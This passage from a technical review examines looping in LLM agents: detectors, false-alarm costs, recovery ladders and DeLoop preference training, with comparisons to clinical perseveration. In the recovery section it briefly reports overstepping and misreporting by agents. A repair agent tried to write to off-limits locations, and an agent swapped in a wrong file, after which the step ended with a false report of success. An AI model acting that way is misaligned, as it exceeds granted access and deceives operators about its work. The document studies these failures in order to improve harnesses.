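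*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same arrangement for a narrower problem, an agent that keeps submitting answers. After three consecutive turns of only submissions, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the answers mean the same thing, and the software ends the run if they do. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) instead runs its judge alongside the rules, so the judge can also catch an unproductive strategy that triggers neither rule.

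The judge needs the user's request as input. The judge in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, mistook legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files, for loops. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) traced this to several faults. The judge did not receive the user's request, and its instructions used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times". The instructions also didn't tell it to compare arguments, so it counted edits to different files as repeats. The corrected version supplies the request and explains that batch work is not a loop.

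### Falling entropy as an early warning

All of these detectors work only after the agent has begun to repeat itself. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* reports an earlier sign in agents that work through a command line. The study calculated the entropy of each action, which is low when what the model will write is nearly certain. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy drifted away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

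The detector uses the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the entropies in a sliding window of recent actions tend to be lower than those from loop-free runs. For example, the loop-free values might be 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the recent values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

1. Pair each recent value with each loop-free value, which gives $3 \times 4 = 12$ pairs.
2. Count the pairs in which the recent value is higher. There is only one, 0.5 against 0.4, so $U = 1$.
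3. Compare this with chance. If there were no real difference, the average would be 6, and a count of 0 or 1 would occur in 2 of the 35 possible orderings, or 5.7%.

Seven values provide only weak evidence, but a real window would contain more values. The test uses only the order of the values, so one extreme value can't dominate the result.

However, the percentage is not a reliable false alarm rate, because the test assumes independent values, while successive actions in a run resemble each other. Repeating the test at every step also creates many chances for a false alarm. Low entropy can be normal when the work is repetitive. An agent adding the same header to its twentieth file should be nearly certain what to write, so the loop-free baseline needs to include routine work like this.

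The gradual decline differs from the result in LoopBench, where entropy collapsed only when verbatim repetition began. The difference may arise because LoopBench tracked tokens within a single text, while this detector tracks whole actions over a run. An agent's choices could narrow long before its wording becomes fixed.

### LoopBench's cumulative sum

Duan and colleagues, who created LoopBench, built their warning system on the model's internal state. A simple classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ based on the average activity in the model's last layer. A score above zero suggests that a loop is near. Single scores are noisy, so the detector adds up how far they exceed a reference value $r$:

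$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long healthy stretch doesn't build up a negative total that would hide a later problem. The detector raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold $h$ for $p$ sentences in a row. Duan and colleagues set $r$ from the average score of responses without loops, and $h$ from the highest sum in a separate set of such responses.

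The following example uses invented scores with $r = -1$, $h = 2$ and $p = 3$.

| Sentence | Score $x_i$ | $x_i - r$ | Sum $S_i$ | Sentences in a row above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3, alarm |

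Sentence 2 has the highest score, but the sum falls back immediately, so the detector raises no alarm. Without the requirement for three in a row, it would have raised a false alarm there. The scores from sentence 5 onwards are lower, but they stay above the reference value, so the sum keeps growing.

Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight models. It gave early warning of 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically about 40 sentences before the repetition began, but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses without a loop. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

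Even the better false alarm rates are too high for ordinary use. About half of the test responses contained loops, which is far more than most agents produce. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of responses without loops. At those rates, if only 5% of responses contained loops, about one alarm in seven would be correct. The detector also does not flag numerical loops, which can be correct output.

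In long runs, the choice of $r$ could cause false alarms. If $r$ equals the average healthy score, healthy sentences raise the sum about as much as they lower it. The sum then wanders, and given enough sentences it will cross any fixed threshold. Setting $r$ a little above the healthy average makes the sum tend back towards zero, but delays the alarm.

Khan and Khan also trained a classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, at layer 28. It scored a degraded step higher than a healthy one in about 84% of comparisons. It added no measurable computing time because the model had already produced the activity that the classifier uses. But they had only 35 labelled examples and chose the best of four layers, so the result shows only that the idea is worth testing further.

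### What false alarms cost

Suppose a detector wrongly raises an alarm on 0.5% of steps in healthy runs. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 500-step run is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 92\%$$

Nearly every long, healthy run would be interrupted. To keep the chance of that below 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one step in 10,000.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because the same harmless behaviour triggers the detector several times. If the same number of false alarms came in bursts of five, about 39% of runs would contain at least one burst. A quiet period after each alarm, like the one in the phone detector, reduces each burst to a single interruption.

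Checking less often also reduces false alarms. Gemini CLI's judge used to start at turn 30 and then, by default, check every three turns. SandyTao520 changed this to turn 40 and every ten turns. Over 500 turns at those intervals, the number of checks falls from 157 to 47. If the judge were wrong in 0.5% of checks, the chance of a false alarm would fall from about 54% to 21%. However, a loop can run for longer before the judge detects it.

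A second check reduces false alarms without this delay. If a rule misfires on 0.5% of healthy steps and a judge wrongly confirms one in ten of those alarms, the false alarm rate falls to 0.05% per step, or about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps. The harness would call the judge only two or three times in such a run.

An alarm is also more likely to be right when loops are common. George and colleagues' combined method wrongly flagged only 2% of healthy runs, but 38% of its alarms were false because so few runs contained a loop. If half the runs had looped, about 98% of its alarms would have been right. A detector that works well with a weak model may therefore become a nuisance with a stronger one that loops less often.

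Users of coding agents have reported several kinds of false alarm:

- In Gemini CLI, a slow search through a large directory set off the loop warning, as LyalinDotCom describes in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*.
- The code editor Cursor cut off a network address written in binary because it contained a long run of zeros. A reply from the company in *False positive in Agent Looping detection* agreed that the zeros were valid.
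- Cursor also interrupted an agent that was trying to click a button beyond the edge of the page, according to *Too aggressive loop detection*. The user thought the retries were sensible.
- In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a Cursor employee acknowledged that long tasks with many changes can trigger the detector by mistake.

We can't tell from such reports how common false alarms are, because few people write in when a detector works. The reports do show that a test set should include waiting, batch edits, sensible retries and intentionally repetitive output. In January 2026, SandyTao520 proposed a setting that lets Gemini CLI users switch detection off, which prevents false alarms but also removes the protection.

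An engineer can measure the detector's false-alarm rate by testing it on healthy runs before letting it interrupt agents. If it raises no alarms in $N$ independent steps, the true rate is below $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 healthy steps without an alarm, or 60 runs of 500 steps, and more if false alarms cluster.

### Which clinical ideas help

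Luria and colleagues' second patient judged other people's errors better than his own, which suggests using an outside observer. The idea transfers well to agents, because even a simple counting program can detect a loop that the agent misses. It is less clear that a second model would do better than the agent itself. Khan and Khan's judge was the same model as the agent, so it may have shared the agent's blind spots. A fair test would give the agent and a separate judge the same log and ask both the same question.

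Clinicians can also record how many responses separate a perseveration from the original response, as Cohen and Dehaene did. For an agent, the distances in past loops help determine how many recent calls the detector should check. Qwen3-8B rarely repeated a call immediately, so a rule that counts only consecutive repeats would miss many of its loops. If the harness keeps only the last few calls word for word and the agent repeats a call from further back, context compression may be the cause.

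Automated measures of speech in dementia are closer to existing detectors. *Correlating natural language processing and automated speech analysis with clinician assessment* (Yeung, Iaboni and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 30 people describing a picture: ten with Alzheimer's disease, ten with mild cognitive impairment and ten who were healthy. Five clinicians rated perseveration from 0 to 3, and their ratings agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Software calculated 540 measures of each recording.

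People with higher perseveration ratings reused words more across utterances, had a smaller vocabulary, and said things less related to the picture. The evidence is limited because most recordings lasted about a minute and contained little or no perseveration. Of the 540 measures, 93 correlated with the ratings, but about 27 would be expected to do so by chance. The measure of repeated words has the same weakness as word overlap in agents.

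The comparison with the picture is more interesting because it scores speech against the current goal instead of against earlier speech. It would work badly for agents if copied directly, because a stuck agent often stays on topic, while a patient who perseverates may drift away from the picture. In the search for Rojhuwas, Gemini 3 spent most of its time on pages about the right district, and those pages would have scored as highly relevant.

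A better version measures progress towards the goal, such as the number of marked servers in the server-counting task, new rows from the Funnel agent's queries, or failing tests in a coding task. In the server-counting run, the second and third searches left the number of marked servers unchanged, and rewording the searches could not have hidden that. Some tasks have no such count until the end, and a difficult bug can take many useful steps before another test passes. A stalled count is therefore best used to confirm a suspicion raised by repeated calls or states. Healthy runs of the same task can show how long a stall is normal.

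## Breaking a loop in progress

When an alarm signals a loop, the harness can add one sentence to the context, end the run, or do something in between. Stronger measures can break more kinds of loop but put more useful work at risk, so it makes sense to begin with the mildest one that fits the cause.

| Measure, mildest first | Cause it can address | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the call repeats an earlier one | the agent isn't using a record it can read | a justified wait or retry |
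| Request to state the goal and list what has failed | the agent keeps to a failed approach | little, unless the list quotes the failed calls |
| More randomness | a strong preference for one wrong action | the accuracy of later choices |
| Summary or fresh context | a history full of repeats | the record of completed work |
| Different model | a step that the first model can't find | time and money |
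| Human | missing information or permission | the person's time |
| Stop | none, but it limits the cost | unfinished work |

The blog post *Inside Kimi Code Agent Engine* describes a similar ladder in a working coding agent. The agent gets a gentle nudge after three identical calls in a row, a specific report after five and a deadlock warning after eight, and the software ends its turn after twelve. If the Funnel agent's 254 identical queries came one after another, this ladder would have prevented 242 of them. But it escalates by count alone, so it treats every loop the same way regardless of cause.

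### What a reminder can do

In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters to run a 16-step analysis of DNA from 476 crayfish. The agent sometimes kept repeating a tool call instead of ending a step. When the harness detected this, it told the agent to stop using tools and write its report on the step. This happened 14 times across six sessions, and the loop ended in 12 of those cases.

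Only eight of those 12 steps then succeeded. In the step that builds a catalogue of genetic data, the nudge ended all three loops, but all three attempts failed. An instruction to write the report helps an agent that has finished its work and can't stop, but not one that still has a problem to solve.

With 14 cases, the true share of loops that the nudge can end could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Some of the loops might have ended without it. Guo and colleagues compared runs with and without the nudge, but they replaced the model with a program written to loop until it received the nudge. That comparison tests whether the harness delivers the message, and a real model may still ignore it.

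Chen and colleagues tested a nudge and an early stop on Qwen3-8B in CodeGym. The loop rate was between 55.3% and 58.7%, compared with 57.3% without either intervention. The loop rate could hardly have shown a benefit, because a run counts as looping from its first repeat and both interventions act only once the agent is already stuck. A better test of a run-time intervention is whether the agent makes progress after the loop is detected and finishes the task.

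Reminders can also help with repeated text. Duan and colleagues, who created LoopBench, added a prompt that guided the model towards an answer after three copies of a sentence or 20 copies of a number pattern. For sentence loops, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 80% of its responses with this prompt, though completed responses can still be wrong. It completed 88% when the early warning system triggered the prompt sooner.

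### Interrupting patients and restating the goal

Clinicians also use interruptions. In *Rehabilitation of Executive Function*, Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002) gave ten people with brain injuries the Hotel test, which allows 15 minutes to do some of each of five tasks. Completing all five would take more than an hour. The patients did worse than healthy volunteers of similar age and IQ, often because they stayed on one task too long.

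The same patients also did the test with occasional tones that interrupted them. They improved significantly, and on important measures they no longer differed significantly from the volunteers. A test of only ten patients could easily miss a real difference, but the improvement is still notable because the tones contained no information about the task. *Longterm compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient*, a report on a person with frontal lobe damage, suggests that such cues help when people associate them with checking what they are doing against their overall goals.

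Goal Management Training teaches people to carry out this review themselves. Over about 20 hours, they practise stopping, recalling the overall goal, dividing it into subgoals and monitoring their performance. Stamenova and Levine's *Effectiveness of goal management training® in improving executive functions* (2019) combined results from 19 groups with about 300 treated people. Scores rose by 0.227 standard deviations on tests of executive function, enough to move an average person to about the 59th percentile, and by 0.297 on tasks closer to everyday life. The first gain fell to 0.140, or about the 56th percentile, after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often.

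These effects are small, and six of the 19 groups had no comparison group. Levine also helped develop the training. The estimated improvement in patients' own ratings hardly changed, from 0.136 after training to 0.128 at follow-up. Stamenova and Levine report that this gain did not last, but the estimate lost statistical significance because fewer groups took part in the follow-up.

Other evidence is mixed:

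- Krasny-Pacini, Chevignard and colleagues (2014), in *Goal Management Training for Rehabilitation of Executive Functions*, reviewed 12 studies of people with brain injuries and found insufficient evidence to support the training on its own.
- *A Naturalistic Intervention to Promote Executive Functions in Primary School Children* summarises a randomised trial by Tornås and colleagues in adults with brain injuries. Of these, 33 received the training, with text messages reading "STOP", and 37 attended educational lectures. The trained group improved on attention tasks and reported fewer problems, with the strongest effects after six months.
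- *A randomized controlled trial of Goal Management Training for executive functioning* compared the training with usual treatment in 81 people who had psychosis or were at risk of it. Trained participants reported more improvement in their executive function.
- *Cognitive rehabilitation in paediatric acquired brain injury* followed up a randomised trial in children after two years. Among the 38 who still took part, those who had received the training did no better than those who had attended an educational workshop.

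The counterpart for an agent is a prompt to state the goal, list what it has tried and choose a different next step. This is one of the closest parallels between clinical practice and work on agents. In Khan and Khan's study, guidance from a judge reduced repetition on tasks prone to loops, and Ye's instruction to switch tools after a failure worked very well for two of four models.

Patients have trouble remembering to start the review, so clinicians prompt them with tones and text messages. A harness can reliably start a review at any step, but the agent may complete it and then repeat the call anyway, as the model that wrote "stop looping" did.

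Manly and colleagues also played their tones during ordinary work, whether or not the person had just made an error. A harness could copy this by asking the agent for a short review every 20 steps or so. This might catch an agent that pursues one bad idea through many different calls, which simple detectors miss. An engineer should compare the review request with an equally frequent message that has no useful content, since the interruption alone may be enough to break the loop.

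### Describing a failure without quoting it

A list of failed attempts can prompt the agent to repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* tested this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible calls, the models had a 6% chance of choosing the one that would fail. The chance rose to 54% once the context included that call and its error message. Most of the increase came from the text of the call. A more helpful error message made almost no difference, while a message that quoted the call made another repeat about twice as likely.

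This seems to contradict the finding that Qwen3-8B repeats a completed call much less often when it can read the record. But Qwen3-8B is several times larger than any of these models, and the harmful effect shrank with size within each model family. A failed call also leaves its task undone, so repeating it may still look like the natural next step. Engineers should check which effect is stronger in their own model before they rewrite its history.

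In the same paper's next experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 tasks at temperature zero, with up to six steps per task. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What happens after a failed call | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The context keeps the call and the error | 7 | 10 |
| Same, with a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls | 4 | 14 |
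| The harness deletes the failed step | 16 | 8 |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | 2 | 8 |
| The context keeps both, but the software blocks the same text | 3 | 10 |
| Description and block together | 1 | 8 |

Deleting the failed step was the worst option for preventing loops. It restored the context to what it had been before the failure, so at temperature zero the model made the same choice again. Descriptions and blocks prevented most loops but did not raise the number of tasks this model solved, although there were too few tasks for small differences to mean much.

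In one run, an agent got around a block while trying to save a converted distance to a file. The tool could not parse one of the call's arguments. When the software blocked the failed call, the agent kept the faulty argument and added fragments of the error message as an extra argument. A program would treat these as new calls, but they contained the same mistake.

Speech therapists follow a similar rule about quoting errors. In *20Q*, Patterson and Coppens (2018) advise therapists not to say the perseverated word, because hearing it further stimulates the wrong answer. This is expert advice rather than a trial result, but it transfers well to agents. A harness can write "the last attempt failed because the content must be plain text" without reproducing the failed call.

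The Treatment of Aphasic Perseveration programme, which Nancy Helm-Estabrooks and colleagues published in 1987, relies more on awareness. The therapist points out the perseveration and helps the patient suppress it while searching for the right word. In the original test, which was very small, patients perseverated less and named more objects correctly. Pointing out a repeat can help an agent that hasn't noticed it. In LLM-WikiRace, however, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged nearly all their loops and often stayed in them, so the method is less suited to them.

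### More randomness and repetition penalties

In the research note on terminal agents, Duan and colleagues (not the LoopBench team) tested two responses to the entropy warning. One was adaptive temperature, which makes the agent's choices more varied when a loop seems likely. The other was summarising the history.

| Model | Loop rate normally | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
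| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature prevented 14% of loops in the first model and 40% in the second, more than summarisation did in either. Summarisation reduced accuracy less in strong models. Most loops still occurred with either measure, so neither would be enough alone.

Raising the temperature can stop an agent from repeating an error, but it also makes other wrong tool calls more likely. That may be acceptable when the agent is searching a website, but it is dangerous when the agent can delete files.

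Pipis and colleagues therefore regard raising the temperature as a stopgap when a model's learning errors are large. An engineer who raises it should restore the normal setting as soon as the agent makes progress. A permanently higher temperature did not help Qwen3-8B in CodeGym. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.7, the loop rate went from 57.3% to 63.3%, although a difference that size over 300 tasks could be due to chance.

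A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. A common version uses a penalty $r$ greater than 1 to change the score $z$ of such a token:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/r & \text{if } z > 0 \\ z \cdot r & \text{if } z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A repetition penalty is a poor fit for tool calls because correct calls often reuse earlier text. To leave its loop, the server-counting agent had to mark the server at row 3, column 0, and those numbers were already in the context. Suppose the token "3" has a score of 12 and the token "4", which has not yet appeared, has a score of 10.5. A penalty of $r = 1.2$ divides the score of "3" by 1.2, lowering it to 10, so greedy decoding picks "4" and writes the wrong row. Chen and colleagues tested a penalty of 1.2, and the loop rate rose to 65.7%.

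### Pauses, summaries and fresh context

To limit perseveration, Patterson and Coppens recommend waiting five to ten seconds between presenting an item and taking the patient's response. They mention a programme called Reducing Aphasic Perseveration that starts with a 20-second delay and gradually shortens it. The delay is meant to let the earlier word's activation fade.

Pauses have no real counterpart in an agent. Text stays in the context until something removes it, so a model that waits 20 seconds receives the same input as before. A delay helps only when something outside the model needs time, such as a job still running on a server. Adding steps between the call and the next decision is no substitute either, since Qwen3-8B was more likely to repeat a call later on than right after it ran.

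An engineer can try to break a loop by removing the repeated text. *LoopGuard* (2026) does this in the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier tokens. On prompts that otherwise always led to loops, constant removal still left 79.8% of the texts looping. Removal that targeted the repeated material and began when a loop was forming left 1.3% looping. It also needed fewer interventions, 4.8 per text instead of 12.5. Cache editing requires direct access to the model, but any harness can delete surplus copies of a call from an agent's history.

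Cutting the history indiscriminately is much riskier. When Chen and colleagues truncated the history, Qwen3-8B looped in 65.3% of runs and solved 18.0% of its tasks, compared with 57.3% and 25.1% when they summarised it. A completely fresh context removes all of the history, so an agent may send a second invoice because it doesn't know it sent the first.

A safer fresh context contains the goal, the current state of the files or web pages, the completed actions with their results, and a short description of what failed and why. The harness should take the state from the environment where it can, because a stuck agent may be wrong about what it has done. A context built this way avoids both the identical context that caused trouble in *Feedback That Backfires* and the long run of copies that can sustain a loop.

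### Another model, a human or a stop

A different model can help when the first one can't find the next step. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, the teacher model often produced an insight its student lacked, but it could also get stuck if it took over too late. The second model should therefore receive the same short account a fresh context would, without the full log of the loop.

The harness should ask a person for help when the agent lacks a password, a permission or a decision that belongs to the user, because none of the other measures can supply these. It should also ask a person before the agent tries again if the repeated action spends money or can't be undone.

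The last resort is to stop the run, which doesn't always mean that the task has failed. Guo and colleagues found six cases where the agent used up its limit of 200 calls even though it had already produced valid output files. Their harness checked the files and accepted the work. Any harness that ends a run should do a similar check before discarding the result or starting again.

Recovery systems can also get stuck. In RADAgent, the agent first tries to fix a failed step and run it again. If that fails, the harness restarts the whole step, and finally it calls a repair agent, which is allowed only one fix. Guo and colleagues tested this process by introducing five faults with the usual file checks switched off. In one case, the harness restarted the step five times until time ran out, without ever calling the repair agent. In another, the agent replaced a damaged file with the wrong one,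 and the step ended with a false report of success.

The repair agent also introduced risks. It applied a fix in six of nine past cases, but in two of the other three it tried to write to off-limits locations. An agent with more power to repair a run needs tighter restrictions. The restart count also has to cover the whole task so that a new attempt doesn't reset it.

### One incident from alarm to recovery

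*Perseveration or the Tower of Babel* (Basso, 2004) offers clinical evidence for choosing a treatment by the cause of the perseveration. It describes two people with high rates of perseveration. One had severe damage to the system that represents word meanings. The other perseverated only in writing, because of damage to a late stage in producing written words. Basso treated the damaged system in each person, and both perseverated far less afterwards. Two cases without a comparison group are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people repeat an old response when the signal for the new one is weak.

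The Funnel agent whose query tool showed only 20 rows of any result can serve as an example. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at the third identical query. The response could go as follows:

1. The harness holds the next call and saves the state. The query only reads data, so the repeats have done no damage.
2. It checks the context. The earlier query and its 20 rows are still there, so restoring a lost record would not help.
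3. It compares the goal with the result. The agent wants the remaining rows and seems not to have taken the display limit into account. A plain reminder would leave that problem in place, and a higher temperature might only change the wording of the query.
4. It adds a note to the latest result: "This tool displays at most 20 rows. Request the next 20, or calculate the total within the query."
5. It lets the agent continue and looks for rows that the agent has not seen before. A request for rows 21 to 40 will closely resemble the old query, so the detector has to compare the results as well as the wording.

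If new rows appear, the loop is over and the harness can return to normal monitoring. If the agent runs the old query again, the harness prompts the agent to state its goal and describe what has failed. The harness then removes all but one copy of the query from the context, in case the repeats are sustaining the loop. Next it gives the task and the note about the limit to another model.

Each measure gets one or two steps to work, and only new rows reset the count. Otherwise the agent could alternate between two useless queries and never reach the next measure. If the second model also fails, the tool may have no way to show the remaining rows, and only a person can fix that. The harness then ends the run and hands over the rows it has, with a clear note that the data are incomplete.

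## Reducing loops through training and redesign, and checking the result

Breaking a loop helps only the current run, and later runs can get stuck in the same way. A lasting fix has to change either the model, through training, or the tools and harness around it.

### How DeLoop learns from an agent's own loops

DeLoop, the training method that Chen and colleagues developed, takes its lessons from the agent's own runs:

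1. Run the agent on training tasks with context compression on, and find every looping action with the exact-repeat rule.
2. Look further along the same run for the first action that is a different call and not itself a loop. If the agent never got out, discard the case.
3. Pair both actions with the history the agent had just before the looping action.
4. Train the model to prefer the later action to the looping one, given that history.

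In the server-counting run, the looping action is the repeated search, and the preferred action is the later call that marked the server as visited. In another pair, the looping action is the repeated search for unvisited land, and the preferred action is to give the final answer.

The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and it can use failed runs. Of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed. The rule checks only whether the preferred action didn't loop, not whether it was a good one. A stricter rule, which required the agent to keep receiving new observations afterwards, did no better.

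The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Let $d^+$ be the change in the log-probability of the preferred action since training began, given the history before the loop. Let $d^-$ be the same change for the looping action. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(d^+ - d^-)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the gap $d^+ - d^-$ grows, that is, as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the looping one. With a smaller $\beta$ (here 0.05), the gap must be larger to reduce the loss by the same amount.

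Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is about 0.69. During one training run, the average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6 for the looping actions and from −44.0 to −51.1 for the preferred actions. The gap between these changes is $-7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9$, so the loss fell to about 0.014 even though the preferred actions became less likely.

The model's choices also show that DeLoop mostly teaches a model what to avoid. At 250 saved points where the agent had looped, training cut repeats of the looping action from 15.6% to 6.0%. The model chose the recorded way out about as often as before (19.2%, compared with 20.8%), but it called Done, which ends the task, in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

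### How DeLoop compares with other methods

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks that they had kept out of training, with the history compressed at 4,096 tokens.

| Method | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Reflexion (the model criticises its own work when it seems stuck) | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Imitating the preferred actions only | 37.7% | 21.3% |
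| Preference training on loops, with pairs built from task outcomes | 22.3% | 25.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Like a nudge, Reflexion acts only after a loop has begun, so the loop rate can't show whether it helps.

The blocker refuses any call that repeats an earlier one and returns the old result with a warning. Its 46.7% loop rate includes these refused calls. Among calls that ran, the rate was 5.7%, slightly below DeLoop's. But the agent still proposed a call that had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker and 13.6% after DeLoop. The model has to write each refused call in full, so the average run still took 14.7 steps, compared with 4.7 for DeLoop.

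A blocker can also hide new information. In the server-counting task, the agent should repeat its search after marking a server, and a blocker that returned the old "3,0" would hide the next server. The blocker had few calls left to block when it was added to DeLoop, though. In a single run of the test, the combination reduced executed loops to 1.3% of tasks, and the agent solved 27.7% of tasks.

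Both the looping action and the preferred action in each pair matter. When Chen and colleagues kept the looping actions but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the history, 41.9% of runs still looped. On a separate set of 128 tasks, a short round of training on random pairs of actions lowered the loop rate from 66.1% to 54.8%, but the rate rose to 69.5% when training lasted as long as DeLoop's. DeLoop reduced it to 5.5% on the same tasks.

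### Errorless learning and learning from mistakes

Training only on the preferred actions resembles errorless learning, a rehabilitation method that prevents mistakes as far as possible while a person learns. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) describes a typical exercise. In the ordinary version, the person sees "BR" and guesses the word. In the errorless version, the therapist immediately gives the answer, "BREAD". People with severe memory problems benefit most from errorless learning, probably because they can't remember which of their guesses were wrong, so they may learn a wrong guess as firmly as a right one.

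*Do Old Errors Always Lead to New Truths?* (2015) tested the idea in 67 people who had executive problems after a brain injury. They practised everyday tasks in eight sessions of either errorless or trial-and-error Goal Management Training. The errorless group improved more on those tasks, by 0.74 standard deviations, which means its average member would have done better than about 77% of the other group. However, Bertens, Kessels and colleagues (2016) analysed other results from the same trial and found that errorless training had no extra benefit for cognition or quality of life.

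Making mistakes can also help people learn. Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?*, compared error-based and errorless learning in 54 adults. Those who learned from errors did better on a task related to the trained one and became more aware of their difficulties, although the groups no longer differed significantly after six months. Errorless practice may therefore suit people who need to master one routine, while error-based practice may suit those who need to adapt it.

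Agents trained by imitation, which avoids errors in training, had six times as many looping runs as those trained with DeLoop and solved fewer tasks. Preference training labels the looping action as wrong and directly lowers its probability, which can't be done with a patient's wrong answer. The reason errorless learning helps patients therefore doesn't apply to agents.

The clinical idea fits the agent's context better than its training. An agent can repeat a failed call that stays in its context, as *Feedback That Backfires* showed with small models. It can therefore make sense to keep the wording of errors out of the context but still use those errors as training material.

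Training a model to imitate successful runs can also undo an earlier reduction in loops. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained a model this way after preference training had left it with a loop rate of 6.5%. The rate rose to 29.7%, and another round of preference training lowered it to 2.3%. Engineers should therefore measure loops again after any further training, even if the training examples contain no loops.

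### Penalties for repeated calls

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring doesn't penalize tool calls, training can itself encourage unnecessary ones. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that redundant calls grew steadily as a small Qwen model learned to use tools.

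Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, charge for every call and charge twice for a repeat. In simplified form, with their default settings, the score of a run is

$$R = V\,[1 + 0.5\tanh(1-u)], \qquad u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{\text{budget}} + m$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the run succeeds, and $m$ is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent never found. The budget is an estimate, made before training, of how many calls the task needs. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

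Suppose a task has a budget of six calls and the agent succeeds with all the evidence. Six different calls give a score of 1. Three extra calls lower the score to 0.77 if they are new and to 0.62 if they are repeats.

A failed run gets partial credit for the evidence it found, with $V$ capped at $b$. Its best possible score is $1.5b$, and the worst score for a successful run is 0.5. If $b$ is below one third, no failed run can outscore a successful one, however few resources it uses.

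On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search, 17.6% of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's runs ended in repetition. In the low-effort setting, training cut its average number of tool calls from 8.3 to 3.4, while its success rate barely changed (40.2% before, 39.8% after). But training also removed calls that the model needed, so it solved fewer questions on four other sets, most of which needed only two facts. On one of these sets, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

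A rival penalty went further and cut a 27-billion-parameter model's tool calls to 0.01 per attempt, which left it almost no chance to repeat one. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can suppress tool use in this way. One safeguard is to allow some extra calls for exploration without penalty. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task that needs four calls carries no penalty until the agent exceeds six.

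DeLoop carries the same risk. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of them, fewer than before any training.

### Redesigning tools and stopping rules

Many engineers can't train the model they use, but they can change what its tools return. Catovic advises separating previews from complete results and stating what a successful reply means. The replies in this table are invented examples.

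| Situation | Reply that invites a repeat | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| The tool shows part of a result | 20 rows, with no comment | "Preview: rows 1 to 20 of 3,412. Set offset to 20 for the next rows." |
| A job is still running | "running" | "Running since 14:02. Check again after 14:20." |
| A table doesn't exist | "query failed" | "No table has this name, so a retry will fail. Available tables: orders, customers." |
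| A search finds nothing | an empty list | "Search complete: no matches in 812 files." |

In the third case, at Funnel, some of the agent's saved instructions referred to tables and fields that did not exist. Software can check such instructions against the real database before a run starts. Claude Opus 4.8 overcame most of these problems but GLM-5.2 did not, so testing with a weaker model can expose design faults that a stronger one works around. Catovic says that GLM-5.2 now works well but gives no figures for loops after the changes.

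The right tools also depend on the model. When Fan and colleagues replaced a set of ready-made tools with a plain command line, their largest model solved more coding tasks at about half the cost. But their smallest model often called tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its runs on command-line tasks ended that way. A tool for keeping a written plan raised the smallest model's success on coding tasks from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the two strongest models, the planning tool mainly removed unnecessary checks after an edit, which cut costs by about 30% but slightly lowered their success rate.

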